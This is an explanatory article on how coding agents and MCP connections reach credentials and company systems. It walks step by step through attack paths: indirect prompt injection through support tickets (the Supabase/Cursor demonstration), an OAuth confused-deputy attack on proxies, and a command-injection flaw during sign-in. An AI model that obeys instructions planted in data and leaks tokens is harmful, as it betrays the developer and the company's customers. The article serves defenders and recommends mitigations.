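# How coding agents and MCP connections reach credentials and company systems, and how a poisoned input extends an attack path

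## What a coding agent can reach on a computer and through its connections

A coding agent is a language model that does programming work by reading files, running commands and calling other software in a loop until the task is done. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent in the code editor Cursor. Developers usually run these agents on their own computers and under their own accounts. Many also connect them to company systems that hold tickets, error reports, source code and customer data. They often do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents discover and call tools offered by other programs.

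This access makes the agent useful, but it is also a security problem. An agent reads a lot of text that its user did not write, such as a customer's support ticket or a file in a downloaded project. Anyone who can write such text can sometimes steer the agent. They don't need a password or a flaw in the operating system, because the agent already has the user's access. Security researchers use the term "attack path" for the chain of steps from something an attacker can write to something the attacker wants to read or change. The agent's access determines where that path can end.

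### The agent loop

The language model inside a coding agent only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a command itself. A program around it, called the harness, loads the model's context (the text the model works from), carries out the actions the model requests and enforces whatever permissions apply.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, describes how the cycle works in Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on the current folder and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the cycle, or a tool call, such as a shell command and its arguments. The harness runs the tool call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the full prompt to the model again. One user request can set off hundreds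 of tool calls.

Suppose a developer asks the agent to find out why a test fails. The model requests a test run, and the harness runs the test and appends the error message to the model's context. The message names a file, so the model requests that file. The file mentions a configuration setting, so the model looks up that setting next. The developer didn't specify any of these steps; the model chose them based on the text it read along the way.

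That text also stays in the prompt. Each new Codex prompt begins with the previous one, unchanged, which lets the provider reuse earlier computation. A ticket the agent read at its third step is therefore still in the prompt at its fortieth, along with everything it has read since, unless the harness has compacted the conversation into a shorter substitute. A sentence in a ticket can cause a command to run only indirectly, by changing which command the model requests and the harness then runs.

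The harness may ask the user for approval before the agent acts. According to Anthropic, Claude Code in Manual mode asks before it edits files or runs commands that can modify the system, but it runs a fixed set of read-only commands, such as those that list a folder or print a file, without asking. In auto mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews actions instead of the user. The programmer Willison noted in 2026, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, that Anthropic had made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

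### Whose permissions the commands carry

Operating systems grant permissions to accounts. When one program starts another, the new process normally runs under the same account, and the system checks that account's permissions regardless of who or what chose the action. The harness, the shell it starts, and any script the shell starts all run as the developer. If the script opens the developer's private key, the permission check gives the same result as if the developer had opened it.

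Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes an optional sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses that shell commands can use. As of October 2026, the sandbox is off by default. Even when it is on, commands can by default read the entire computer, including credential files, apart from certain denied directories. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so users have to name the files and variables themselves. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a guide for its staff and students, also says that a shell command can reach authentication keys because the program comes with no file restrictions configured.

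Codex has tighter defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its sandbox is on by default, blocks network access for commands and limits writing to the project folder. Preventing Codex from reading particular secrets still requires a separate rule, which OpenAI recommends. Both products' defaults have changed repeatedly, so anyone relying on them should check the installed version.

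What the developer's account can normally read includes the following local credentials, that is, keys, tokens and passwords on the machine itself.

| Local credential | Where it usually lies | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | In the memory of a running program, which passes a copy to each program it starts | Whatever token the user or a start-up script put there, often for a code host or package registry |
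| `.env` file | In the project folder, as plain text | The application's database, payment provider or other outside services |
| SSH private key | In a hidden folder of the user's home directory | Remote servers and code repositories |
| Cloud login | In the home directory, in a folder that the provider's command-line tool creates | Storage, databases and machines in the company's cloud account |
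| Package-registry login | In a configuration file or an environment variable | The right to publish software packages under the user's name |
| Browser session | In the browser's profile folder, as cookies | Websites where the user is signed in |

Some of these are easier to take than others. A `.env` file is perhaps the easiest, since it sits in the agent's working folder, and a rule against reading files outside that folder doesn't protect it. An environment variable can be read without file access. OpenAI warns developers who build on its agent service that code the agent generates can read the key in its environment, and advises them to keep third-party credentials out of that environment. An SSH key may have a passphrase, but a helper program often holds the unlocked key in memory and will sign for other processes under the same account. Browser sessions are the least certain to be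 usable, because several browsers encrypt their cookies with a key protected by the operating system, so a copy of the cookie file alone may be useless.

Claude Code can read files outside the project folder. In Manual mode, it asks before its file-reading tools do so, and Anthropic says that read-only shell commands have broader read access. In auto mode, the file tools read outside the folder without asking.

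The agent can also reach systems beyond the machine. Each credential gives it access to another system, limited by the credential's scope, which is the set of actions and data it permits. A cloud login with a wide scope can matter far more than anything on the laptop. Some credentials are static tokens, which stay valid until someone revokes them. If one leaks during a ten-minute session, whoever has the copy can use it for months.

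### MCP servers and skills

An agent can get into company systems by finding a key and using it from the shell. The MCP standard provides a more orderly way in, by connecting a host to servers. The host is the application the user runs, here the coding agent's harness or the editor around it. A server is a program that offers tools and data. The host creates one client for each server, which only maintains the connection to that server.

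Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* uses the code editor Visual Studio Code as its example. The editor creates a separate client for each server the user connects, such as a server for local files or the server of Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. A server can offer tools, which are functions such as a database query; resources, which are data such as the layout of that database; and prompts, which are reusable templates. The client requests the list of tools, which includes each tool's name, description and required inputs. The host, in this case the editor, combines the tools from all connected servers into one registry for the model. The model calls these tools much as it runs a shell command. The harness sends the request and adds the result to the prompt as text.

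MCP servers can be local or remote, and the difference affects what an attacker could reach. A local server is a process on the user's machine that has the permissions of an ordinary program and exchanges messages with the host through standard input and output. Model Context Protocol's *Security best practices* advises clients to warn users that local servers run with the client's privileges. Anthropic says that in Claude Code they run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. Bolin reports that Codex's sandbox covers only its own shell tool, so MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. A developer who confines the agent's shell commands may therefore still leave its local MCP servers unconfined.

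A remote MCP server runs on the provider's machines and serves many clients over the network. It cannot directly read files on the developer's laptop, but it can access the provider's system through the sign-in the developer granted it. A remote ticketing server can therefore read and write tickets, and a remote database server can run queries, both with the developer's rights.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) sets out the principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and makes the host responsible for enforcing this boundary. A ticketing server therefore cannot query the database server without going through the host. But the results of both servers enter the same prompt, so this isolation does not stop the model from copying a value from a database result into a ticket reply. Each server receives what looks like an ordinary,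 properly formed request. The protocol leaves the handling of the text in the prompt to the application.

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that the agent loads when a task seems to call for it. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), a survey of the research, describes skills as a layer above tools. A skill for Claude Code, for example, can specify which tools to use, in what pattern and under what guidelines. Even a skill that gives the agent no access to new systems adds instructions that the model tends to follow, and any scripts it includes run under the user's account, like everything else the agent runs.

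### Why the model cannot keep data and instructions apart

Most software can separate commands from data. When a shop's website looks up a customer's name, it can send the query and the name to the database separately, and the database will treat the name as data even if it contains a command. Programs that paste the two together are open to SQL injection, an old and well-understood attack in which a visitor types a command into a form, and the fix is to send them separately.

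A language model has no comparable separation to restore. The system's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a stranger's ticket all reach it as one sequence of tokens, the units of text that it processes. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that following instructions in content is what makes models useful, and that they cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Providers do label the parts of a prompt to indicate how much weight the model should give each one. Bolin explains that in OpenAI's interface, each item of the initial prompt has a role, with priority decreasing from system to developer to user to assistant. Whether the model follows these priorities depends on its training, and the harness cannot guarantee it.

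Developers also want the agent to act on what it reads, a difficulty that better labels would not remove. A good bug report contains steps to reproduce the fault, written by a stranger, and an agent that refused to follow them would be of little use. A malicious report may contain steps in the same form. The two differ in the writer's purpose and the effect of the steps, and neither is marked in the text.

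Indirect prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in material that an agent reads, so that the agent follows them as if its user had given them. A ticket, issue, log entry, web page or file that carries such instructions is a poisoned input. The user is the victim and may never see the text, whereas in a jailbreak the user talks the model out of its own rules. The attacker needs little access to begin with. The weakest adversary in Maloyan and Namiot's scheme can post issues and code comments and publish web pages, but cannot get into private repositories or any system behind a login.

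Maloyan and Namiot conclude that training models to rank instructions by source reduces attacks through poisoned inputs but does not eliminate them. Their paper is a survey with no new experiments, and the studies it covers predate the models of 2026. Harness design also helps. Claude Code, for example, reads fetched web pages in a context window separate from the main conversation. Anthropic still tells users that no system is completely immune, even though it has a commercial incentive to claim more. Willison objects to products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, because that rate is a failing grade in web security and a malicious instruction can be phrased in endlessly many ways. Agents do not obey every instruction they read, but nobody can count on them to refuse the malicious ones.

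An older idea in computer security explains why the usual defences do not notice. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. Schneider, in *Why MCP security is different*, applies the idea to MCP servers, which may act with high privileges without knowing which user a request came from. It fits the agent at least as well. The writer of a support ticket has no right to query the company's database. The agent has that right, and if the ticket's text induces it to run the query, every access check passes, since the request really does come from an authorised account. The logs will show the developer's account doing something that it may do. (The protocol's own security guide uses the term more narrowly, for a flaw in the sign-in process of servers that stand between a client and an outside service. The broad sense is the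 one that matters here.)

### The lethal trifecta and the number of routes

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, retrieve the private data they specify, and send it to the attacker. He objects to MCP in particular because it encourages users to mix tools from different makers, and no maker can foresee which other tools its own will be combined with.

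People most easily overlook the exits, which are any actions by which data can leave the agent's control. The obvious exit is a network request, and Claude Code in Manual mode requires approval before it runs common download commands. However, a rule that forbids such a command matches the command as written, so Anthropic points users who want a block that doesn't depend on the wording to the sandbox's network limits. Data can also leave without a download command. Willison mentions loading an image from an address that contains the stolen data, or showing the user a link to click. The agent can also put the data in a reply on a public ticket or in a new row of a database table that the attacker can read.

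Sometimes one connection supplies everything an attack needs. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of the server for the database service Supabase, which can read customers' messages, read private tables and write to a table that customers see. Willison notes that setting the server to read-only removes its way to send data out. Any other ways the agent has to send data out remain open.

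The trifecta describes data theft, which is only one of five aims that Maloyan and Namiot say an attacker might have. The others are inserting malicious code, gaining privileges, disrupting work and establishing lasting access. Only data theft requires a way to send data out. An agent that cannot send anything out can still delete a branch or write a back door into the code if it reads untrusted text and has permission to make changes.

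For theft, the three conditions allow a rough count. Take an imaginary agent that reads 2 sources that outsiders can write to, perhaps a public issue tracker and the web. It can reach 5 secrets and has 3 exits. A route consists of one source, one secret and one exit, and because everything the agent reads shares one context, any source can in principle combine with any secret and any exit:

2 × 5 × 3 = 30 possible routes.

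Now the developer adds a single ticketing connection. It reads text from outside, holds a token that the agent can reach and can post replies, so it adds one to every factor:

3 × 6 × 4 = 72 possible routes.

Adding the ticketing connection more than doubled the total number of routes. Only one of the 42 new routes runs entirely through the ticketing system, from a ticket to the ticketing token to a reply. The other 41 combine part of the new connection with something that was already there. For example, a stranger's ticket could lead the agent to an existing SSH key, which the agent then sends out in a reply. A security review of the ticketing product alone would miss these 41 routes.

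If the developer blocks the new connection from posting replies, the number of routes for theft falls to 3 × 6 × 3 = 54. The routes disappear only if one of these factors reaches zero, which is hard to arrange because a working agent has to read something and usually has to send something.

The figures count routes and don't measure how likely an attack is to succeed. A well-guarded browser cookie counts the same as a plain-text password file, and the figures include combinations that a sandbox or an approval prompt might block. An agent with 72 routes may resist every attack and so be safer than an agent with one route that works every time.

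## How MCP connections hold credentials, and how often these are exposed

The ticketing connection in the example above came with a token, as most MCP connections do. How easily someone can steal that credential, and what they can do with it, depends largely on whether the server is local or remote. A local server usually uses a key that the developer has copied into a file. A remote server can instead send the developer to a sign-in page under OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access to an account without sharing the password.

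### A key for a local server

Suppose a developer wants the agent to read tickets through a local MCP server. The developer creates a key on the ticketing service and pastes it into the harness's MCP configuration file, beside the command that starts the server. When the harness launches the server, it passes the key as an environment variable, and the server attaches the key to every request it sends to the ticketing service. The model only generates the tool call, so the key never has to enter the prompt. But the key is still in a file that the agent can often open with its other tools.

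According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), from the 28 July 2026 version of the specification, local servers that communicate through standard input and output should take their credentials from the environment and not follow the OAuth procedure. The developer decides how the credential gets there. The configuration file can contain the key itself, or only a reference to a variable or to a secret manager, a program that stores keys and releases them on request.

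Many developers keep keys in plain-text files, partly because the setup instructions tell them to. *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, by the security vendor TrendAI, reports that around 48% of the MCP servers it reviewed had instructions recommending insecure ways of storing secrets. A key in a plain-text file can leak even when no language model is involved. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, lists several ways this can happen: an attacker uses a flaw in unrelated software to read files on the machine, another user of a shared computer opens the file, or a backup tool copies it to cloud storage.

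Other local MCP servers are a further risk because they run under the same account and can usually read the same files. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the source code of 2,562 servers from the directory MCP Market and found calls to network functions in 1,438, system functions (such as starting another program) in 1,237 and file functions in 613. The study did not run the code, and a ticketing server needs the network to do its job, so the counts show what the servers could do, not whether they misused it. The study also predates most of today's servers. Its main observation, which still matters here, is that MCP had nothing like the permission prompts a phone shows before an app reads the user's files, so a server installed to format text could read the ticketing key stored under the same account.

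### Secrets in public configuration files

Developers sometimes commit these configuration files to public repositories along with their code. Hush Security, a vendor, searched GitHub for the configuration filenames that major coding agents use and analysed around 82,000 files. It found literal secrets in 12% of credential slots, the places where a credential belongs, such as an environment value or an authentication header, according to Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files*. The other slots held references to variables or secret managers, prompts for the user, placeholders or nothing. The 12% is a share of slots, so it doesn't measure how many files or developers exposed a secret.

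Hush did not try any of the credentials, and their owners may have revoked some. Because 55% of the literals matched no known vendor's format, Hush had to guess whether those were secrets, based on the name of the setting, the length of the value and how random the characters looked. This will have produced some errors. A scanner that searches only for known key formats would miss more than half of what Hush found, including the values that Hush classified as tokens for companies' internal MCP servers.

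What a thief could do with a working key depends on its scope and lifetime. Hush reports three figures on this, each with a different base:

| Hush's finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a whole organisation, account, workspace or database | 53% | Credentials whose scope Hush could classify |
| No expiry by default | 80% | Credentials with a defined expiry policy |
| Both broad and non-expiring by design | 24% | All literal secrets found |

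The first two figures exclude the secrets that Hush could not classify, while the last, 24%, includes them in the total. Multiplying the first two therefore does not give the share of all secrets that were both broad and permanent. Still, 24% is a lot for keys that give access to far more than one project and never expire on their own.

Deleting a key from the file doesn't help much either, because Git, which records a project's changes, keeps earlier versions. Hush checked up to seven earlier versions of each of 7,681 configurations that contained credentials. In 243 of them, about 3%, someone had removed a secret from the current file but left it in the history. The count excludes secrets deleted more than seven versions ago. The remedy is to revoke the key at the service that issued it.

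GitHub's search covers only each project's main branch, omits copies of projects and caps the number of results, so Hush calls its figures lower bounds. That makes sense for the number of exposed secrets, but is less clear for the 12%. Published files may contain fewer literal keys than private files, because their authors know that strangers will see them, or more, because careless authors are the ones who publish configuration files.

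### A token for a remote server

OAuth replaces the pasted key with a token that the developer gets by signing in. The client, inside the harness, receives the token and presents it to the MCP server, which checks it. An authorization server issues the token, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's account of MCP authorization. This server may belong to the same company as the MCP server or to a different one, as when the employer's sign-in service issues the token.

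If the ticketing service offers a remote MCP server, the sign-in under the July 2026 version goes as follows:

1. The client sends the MCP server a request without a token. The server refuses it and tells the client where to find a description of the server, which names its authorization server.
2. The client looks up the authorization server's addresses and identifies itself. It can point to a web address that describes it, use an identity registered in advance, or register on the spot, a method that the July version deprecates.
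3. The client invents a one-time secret and opens the user's browser at the sign-in page. The request carries a value computed from the secret, the address of the MCP server that the token is for, and the scopes the client wants.
4. The user signs in and approves. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client's callback address with a short code.
5. The client exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token. It may also get a refresh token, with which it can obtain new access tokens later.
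6. The client attaches the access token to every request it sends to the MCP server.

Steps 3 and 5 use a one-time secret, a method called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). A thief who intercepts the code in step 4 cannot exchange it without the secret, which the client has not yet sent. A client on a laptop needs this protection because it has no safe place to store a permanent secret of its own.

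The developer has now connected the agent without creating or copying a key, but the client has to store the tokens, which can be stolen. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that requests made with a stolen token look legitimate to the server. A valid token also doesn't protect against a poisoned ticket, because the user has already signed in the client that reads it.

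### What the specification requires of tokens

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) says the July version of MCP hardens authorization. Authorization is still optional, even for remote servers, so a server that requires no credential complies with the protocol. For servers that use OAuth, the main rules cover token audience, scope and lifetime.

The audience of a token is the server it is meant for. The client must name the MCP server in both the sign-in request and the token request, and the server must reject any token that was not issued for it. This check prevents a thief from using a stolen ticketing server token on the database server. The check also depends on the authorization server being able to write the audience into the token. Model Context Protocol requires clients to name the server even if the authorization server cannot use this information.

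The rules on scope are weaker. A server should state which scopes a request needs, and a client should ask only for those. If the agent later tries something the token doesn't cover, the server refuses and names the missing scope, and the client can ask the user to approve it. For example, a developer might first let the agent read tickets, then approve writing when it tries to reply to one.

This arrangement is sensible, but when the client requests a new scope, it also requests all its earlier ones again so that earlier tasks keep working. Permissions therefore tend to accumulate. After a few weeks, the agent may hold a token that can read, reply to and delete tickets when its current task only requires reading them.

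Authorization servers should, but don't have to, issue short-lived access tokens, which limit the damage from a leak. For clients that cannot keep a permanent secret, they must replace the refresh token regularly so that a stolen copy doesn't work indefinitely. A static key in a configuration file has none of these protections unless the service that issued it adds them.

### Passing tokens onward and the confused deputy

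Many remote MCP servers are proxies that hold no data themselves and translate the agent's tool calls into requests to another company's service. The specification forbids a proxy from forwarding the client's token to that service, although doing so would save a second sign-in. The proxy must obtain a separate token issued for that service.

The Model Context Protocol security guide gives several reasons not to forward tokens. A forwarded token can bypass request limits and monitoring on the proxy. The other service's logs may show the request as coming from the wrong party, which makes an incident harder to investigate. And if several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use the token on the others.

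Obtaining a separate token creates its own opening, however. This is the narrower sense in which the guide uses the term "confused deputy". Imagine a proxy that connects agents to an outside document service. The service knows the proxy under one fixed identity, whichever client is behind it. The attack then goes like this:

1. A developer connects an agent through the proxy and approves the access on the document service's consent page. The service sets a cookie in the developer's browser so that it need not ask again about this proxy.
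2. The attacker registers a client of their own with the proxy, giving a callback address under the attacker's control, and sends the developer a link.
3. The developer clicks. The document service finds the cookie, takes the request for another one from the proxy the developer has already approved, and skips the consent page.
4. The proxy receives the document service's approval, issues a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's address.
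5. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and uses the proxy as the developer, with access to the developer's documents.

The developer gave the proxy legitimate authority, and the proxy uses it for a stranger. No language model is involved, and the agent's harness would show nothing unusual. The attack needs all four conditions: the fixed identity, open registration, the cookie, and a proxy that doesn't ask for consent itself. To remove the last condition, the proxy must show its own consent page before it forwards anyone to the document service. The page must name the client, the requested scopes and the callback address, and the proxy must remember the answer separately for each client. Open registration has been deprecated, which should make the attack rarer over time, but according to Model Context Protocol, the attack still applies to some proxies.

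Proxies often get this wrong, at least in the one sample that researchers have tested closely. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) examined the sign-in process of 119 remote servers, 81 of which connected onward to another service. All 119 had at least one flaw. On 114 servers, anyone could anonymously register a client with any callback address. 81 servers accepted sign-ins without PKCE or with a weakened form of it. On 72, the consent page did not show the callback address, so users could not see that the authorization code was about to go to the wrong place.

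Zhou and colleagues ran controlled tests and stopped before taking over any real user's account. Their percentages don't apply to OAuth servers in general. They found 2,428 OAuth servers but could automate their tests only on those with open registration, where registration flaws are most common. They also excluded 316 servers that they couldn't access because of strict enterprise controls, and these may well have been among the better protected.

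### A flaw in the sign-in step

During sign-in, the client follows addresses that the server gives it. The protocol's security guide describes how a malicious server can use this to send the client to an address inside the client's own network, such as the internal service from which a cloud machine fetches its credentials.

OpenCode, a coding agent made by the company Anomaly, had a more direct version of the problem. The security firm Pillar Security found the flaw, and The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) reported it in October. When a developer began to sign in, the MCP server supplied the address of the sign-in page. On Windows, OpenCode passed this address to a helper program, which placed it inside a shell command without neutralising special characters. A malicious server could hide a command in the address, and that command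 would run with the developer's own access, including to every local credential on the machine. The developer only had to start the sign-in. Checking that the address was an ordinary secure web address would not have stopped the attack, because the malicious address would have passed that check.

Pillar rated the flaw critical. Anomaly fixed it on 28 September but published no security advisory, saying that servers a user chooses to configure lie "outside our trust boundary". That reasoning has some merit for local servers, since installing a malicious one already compromises the user, but it doesn't carry over to remote servers. A developer who connects a remote server to handle tickets, for example, has no reason to expect that it can run commands on the laptop. The server may also have been safe when the developer added it and have changed hands since. Without an advisory, vulnerability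 scanners will not flag the affected versions (1.0.137 to 1.18.32), so users have to check for themselves. A nearly identical flaw was found in July 2025 in mcp-remote, which connects local clients to remote servers.

### How many remote servers ask for a credential

Two 2026 studies measured how often servers on the public internet use OAuth, and their main figures look hard to reconcile. In May, Zhou and colleagues found that 40.55% of servers had no authentication. In August, the independent researcher Padilla reported in *Exposed by Design* that 91.8% lacked OAuth.

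Zhou and colleagues used two search engines that index devices and services on the internet to find 28,715 candidates, of which 7,973 responded as live MCP servers. A manual check of 100 found one mistake. Of the live servers, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools, 2,312 (29.00%) relied on a static token or API key, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth. Padilla drew on eleven sources, including package registries and MCP directories, confirmed 640 servers over four scans in July, and audited 414 of them. Of those audited, 380 lacked OAuth.

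Part of the gap comes from different definitions. A server that requires an API key has authentication but lacks OAuth, so the May study's closest equivalent to Padilla's 91.8% is the sum of its first two groups, 69.55%.

The rest probably comes from which servers each study kept. A remote server that follows the OAuth procedure refuses the first request that arrives without a token. Padilla left servers out of the audit if they answered the first contact with an authentication error, which removes many of the servers that do what the specification asks. The effect can be large. Take 1,000 servers divided as in the May study, 305 with OAuth and 695 without. If four-fifths of the OAuth servers refuse the first contact and drop out, 61 remain, and the share without OAuth becomes

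695 ÷ (695 + 61) ≈ 92%.

So the two studies could have looked at much the same population. This is only an illustration, since some servers with static tokens would drop out as well, and the studies differed in their sources and dates. The population also changes quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later.

Padilla at one point mislabels the 91.8% as a rate of "unauthenticated servers". The paper counts servers that exposed tools without any credential in only one scan, where it found 106 among 464, or about 23%. That count and the 40.55% from May are the relevant figures for how many servers a stranger can use, and they suggest about a quarter to two-fifths of the servers that these methods can find. All of this data predates the specification of 28 July, so it cannot show whether the new rules have changed anything.

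Zhou and colleagues checked a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One, however, was a company's customer database, with over 5,000 records of names, phone numbers and addresses. Its owner had meant it for internal use and had left out authentication by mistake.

These figures largely omit servers inside companies. Both studies could reach only what is visible from the public internet, and Hush could read only public files. Behind a firewall, a company may require its own sign-in for every server, or it may require no credential because it trusts everyone on the network. An internal server can also lack a credential by mistake, as in the customer database case. None of the three studies could measure how many internal servers require no credential. The firewall keeps strangers from connecting to such a server, but an agent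 on an employee's laptop is already inside the network and can still read a stranger's ticket.

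## A support ticket that exposes a private database: Supabase and Cursor

In July 2025, the AI security company General Analysis showed how a customer's support ticket could lead a coding agent to reveal a company's private tokens. The agent was Cursor's, connected to the MCP server of the database service Supabase. General Analysis staged the attack in an example support system, so no real company lost data. The demonstration proves the attack path exists but doesn't measure how often it would succeed.

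### How the attack ran

In the example, a company runs its support desk on a Supabase database. Customers write in through a web application, and support workers answer from a dashboard. The same database has a private table, `integration_tokens`, with keys to outside services. From the account that Willison gives, and from a later retelling in Weights & Biases' *Defending against MCP prompt injection attacks*, the attack went as follows:

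1. The attacker files a support ticket as a customer. The message contains instructions for the agent in Cursor, telling it to read the token table and post the contents in the same ticket.
2. The ticket sits in the database like any other.
3. A developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets.
4. The model requests a database query. The Supabase server runs it and returns the customers' messages, including the attacker's, which enter the prompt.
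5. The model follows the attacker's instructions and requests a query that reads the whole token table.
6. It then requests another query, which adds a message containing the tokens to the attacker's ticket.
7. The attacker reloads the ticket page and reads them.

The developer had asked only for a list. Weights & Biases, which makes machine learning tools, thinks a support worker would not find such a ticket especially suspicious. That is debatable, because the original message addressed the agent by name. But even a suspicious support worker might not know that a developer's agent would later read the ticket.

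### Row-level security and the service_role key

The company in the example had protected its data with row-level security. Supabase databases run on Postgres, a widely used database program in which every connection acts under a role, and each role has rights to certain tables. Row-level security adds a rule, called a policy, that the database checks for each row. For example, a policy on the message table might let customers read only the messages in their own tickets, even if they request every message. The database applies the policy itself, so a bug in the web page can't bypass it.

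Some work requires all the rows, such as a nightly billing run for every customer. Supabase gives trusted programs like this a key for a role called `service_role`, which has a Postgres exemption from row-level security. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* quotes Supabase's warning that service keys should never be "used in the browser or exposed to customers". The agent in the demonstration worked under this role. The attacker never saw the key but could influence what the agent did with it.

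Willison and Pomerium say the agent bypassed row-level security. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) calls that a misconception and says the policies "remain fully enforced", but grants that the server ran with higher privileges in this case. The two sides agree on the facts. Row-level security had no flaw, and the policies still applied to customers and support workers, but they didn't restrict the role the agent used. A developer who read only that the policies remained enforced could easily believe, wrongly, that the data was safe.

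### What each party can read and write

A small example shows where the protection failed. Suppose the database holds two messages and two tokens, and the customer Ben is the attacker.

| Ticket | Customer | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | Ana | The export button does nothing. |
| 102 | Ben | The app has stopped syncing. (Instructions for the agent follow.) |

| Token belongs to | Opens |
|---|---|
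| Ana | Her calendar |
| Carl | His payment account |

Access to these tables, following the roles that Pomerium and Weights & Biases describe, looks like this:

| Who | Role | Reads messages | Writes messages | Reads tokens | Writes tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | `anon`, for the public form | Ticket 102 | Ticket 102 | None | None |
| Support worker | A limited support role | Tickets assigned to the worker or the team | Replies to those tickets | None | None |
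| Agent | `service_role` | All | All | All | All |

Neither Ben nor the support worker can read the token table. Copying tokens into Ben's ticket requires reading that table and writing to the message table, and only the agent can do both.

When Ben reloads the page, row-level security correctly lets him read the new message because it belongs to ticket 102. The policy controls who may read a row, but it doesn't track where the row's text came from. Once the agent has copied Carl's token into a message on Ben's ticket, Ben can read the token as part of his conversation.

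Connecting the agent under the narrower support role would have stopped this theft. The database would have refused the query for the tokens even if the model had followed the instructions in Ben's message. Pomerium recommends this approach, with read-only credentials limited to tables without sensitive data. It also recommends a gateway that checks each request between the agent and the database, which is the kind of product it sells.

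A support role can still expose one customer's messages to another. The agent could read Ana's message and copy it into Ben's ticket, and support messages often contain addresses or account details. If the agent had only Ben's rights, it couldn't give him other customers' data, but it also couldn't list their tickets for the developer. The role therefore has to match the task. Listing tickets requires access to the ticket tables but not to the tokens.

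### One connection and one tool

The Supabase server alone gave the agent the outsider's text, the private data and a way to send that data out. The agent wrote the data to an ordinary row in a database table, and the company's own website then displayed that row to the attacker.

The attack required only one tool, the server's `execute_sql`, which runs any query the model writes. The agent could use it to fetch the tickets, read the tokens and post the message. A company that reviews its connections for dangerous combinations might therefore find none, because it has connected only one server.

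This also makes approval prompts less useful. Supabase recommends keeping on the setting in Cursor and Claude Code that asks the user to approve each tool call. It also warns about the option to always approve a tool, about users who grow tired of prompts, and about text that runs off the screen. If a developer permanently approves `execute_sql` after a harmless query, the agent can later run the queries that steal the tokens without asking. Developers who check every call can stop the theft only if they notice that a request to list tickets has led to a query on the token table.

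Instead of filing a support ticket, a customer can put instructions in any field that accepts free text, such as the second line of a delivery address. The agent may then read them during a routine shipping query, when the developer has no reason to expect messages from strangers in the results.

### How Supabase responded

Some of Supabase's first measures limit what the server can do, and the others try to make the model ignore instructions in the data.

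Read-only mode belongs to the first group. It blocks the route the demonstration used to get the tokens out, but the agent could still read them into its prompt. Supabase says prompt injection remains the "number one concern" even in this mode.

According to Supabase, read-only mode at least runs queries under a read-only Postgres user, so the database itself refuses any change. That is harder to get around than a restriction in the server's own code. For example, Datadog Security Labs found a flaw in Anthropic's reference Postgres server, which was supposed to be read-only, that let a caller run arbitrary SQL.

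Project scoping limits the server to one Supabase project. Without it, an agent working on a small test app can also reach the company's other databases. Scoping would not have stopped the demonstrated attack, because the tickets and tokens were in the same project. Supabase also sorts the server's tools into feature groups that a developer can switch off. Switching off the tools that deploy code blocks some other attacks, but this one needed only the database group.

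The second group of measures applies to the text that the model receives. The server wraps each query result in a warning not to follow instructions found inside it. Supabase tested the warnings on less capable models, which it considers more susceptible to prompt injection, and also experimented with using language models to detect dangerous content. In July 2025, a Supabase engineer said that the company had added the warnings a few weeks earlier and that the published attacks had stopped working.

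By September, Supabase had concluded that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. It advised developers never to connect agents directly to production data (the live data of real users). It recommended development databases, separate test copies or data with the personal details disguised.

For the support desk, this advice would remove two of the three things the attack needs. A test database with invented tickets contains no message from Ben, and its tokens can be fake. But the developer also can't use it to look up the latest real tickets. Supabase acknowledged that many people who build apps mainly by prompting a model have no separate test database and work directly on the live one. They run the greatest risk and would have to change their way of working the most to follow the advice.

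Supabase also said that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP. This is limited evidence, because Supabase was describing its own product and victims might not notice a theft through an authorised connection.

### Whether warnings can protect a database

Other programmers objected that a warning in a query result is not a security boundary. The warning enters the same prompt as the attacker's message, so it makes a harmful response less likely but cannot rule one out.

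Supabase's tests on weaker models have the same limit. They show that those models resisted the attacks Supabase tried, but an attacker can write new ones. Weaker models may also not be the hardest test. The attack requires the agent to find a table, read it and write the result somewhere else, and it might fail simply because a weak model can't complete all the steps.

The defenders of such measures reply that no security is perfect, and that companies also trust employees who can be deceived. Several imperfect protections may together make the risk acceptable. This is a fair point where attempts are costly or the possible loss is small, but filing a support ticket usually costs nothing. Suppose a warning stops 99% of attacks and an attacker files 100 differently worded tickets, all of which the agent reads. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

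1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

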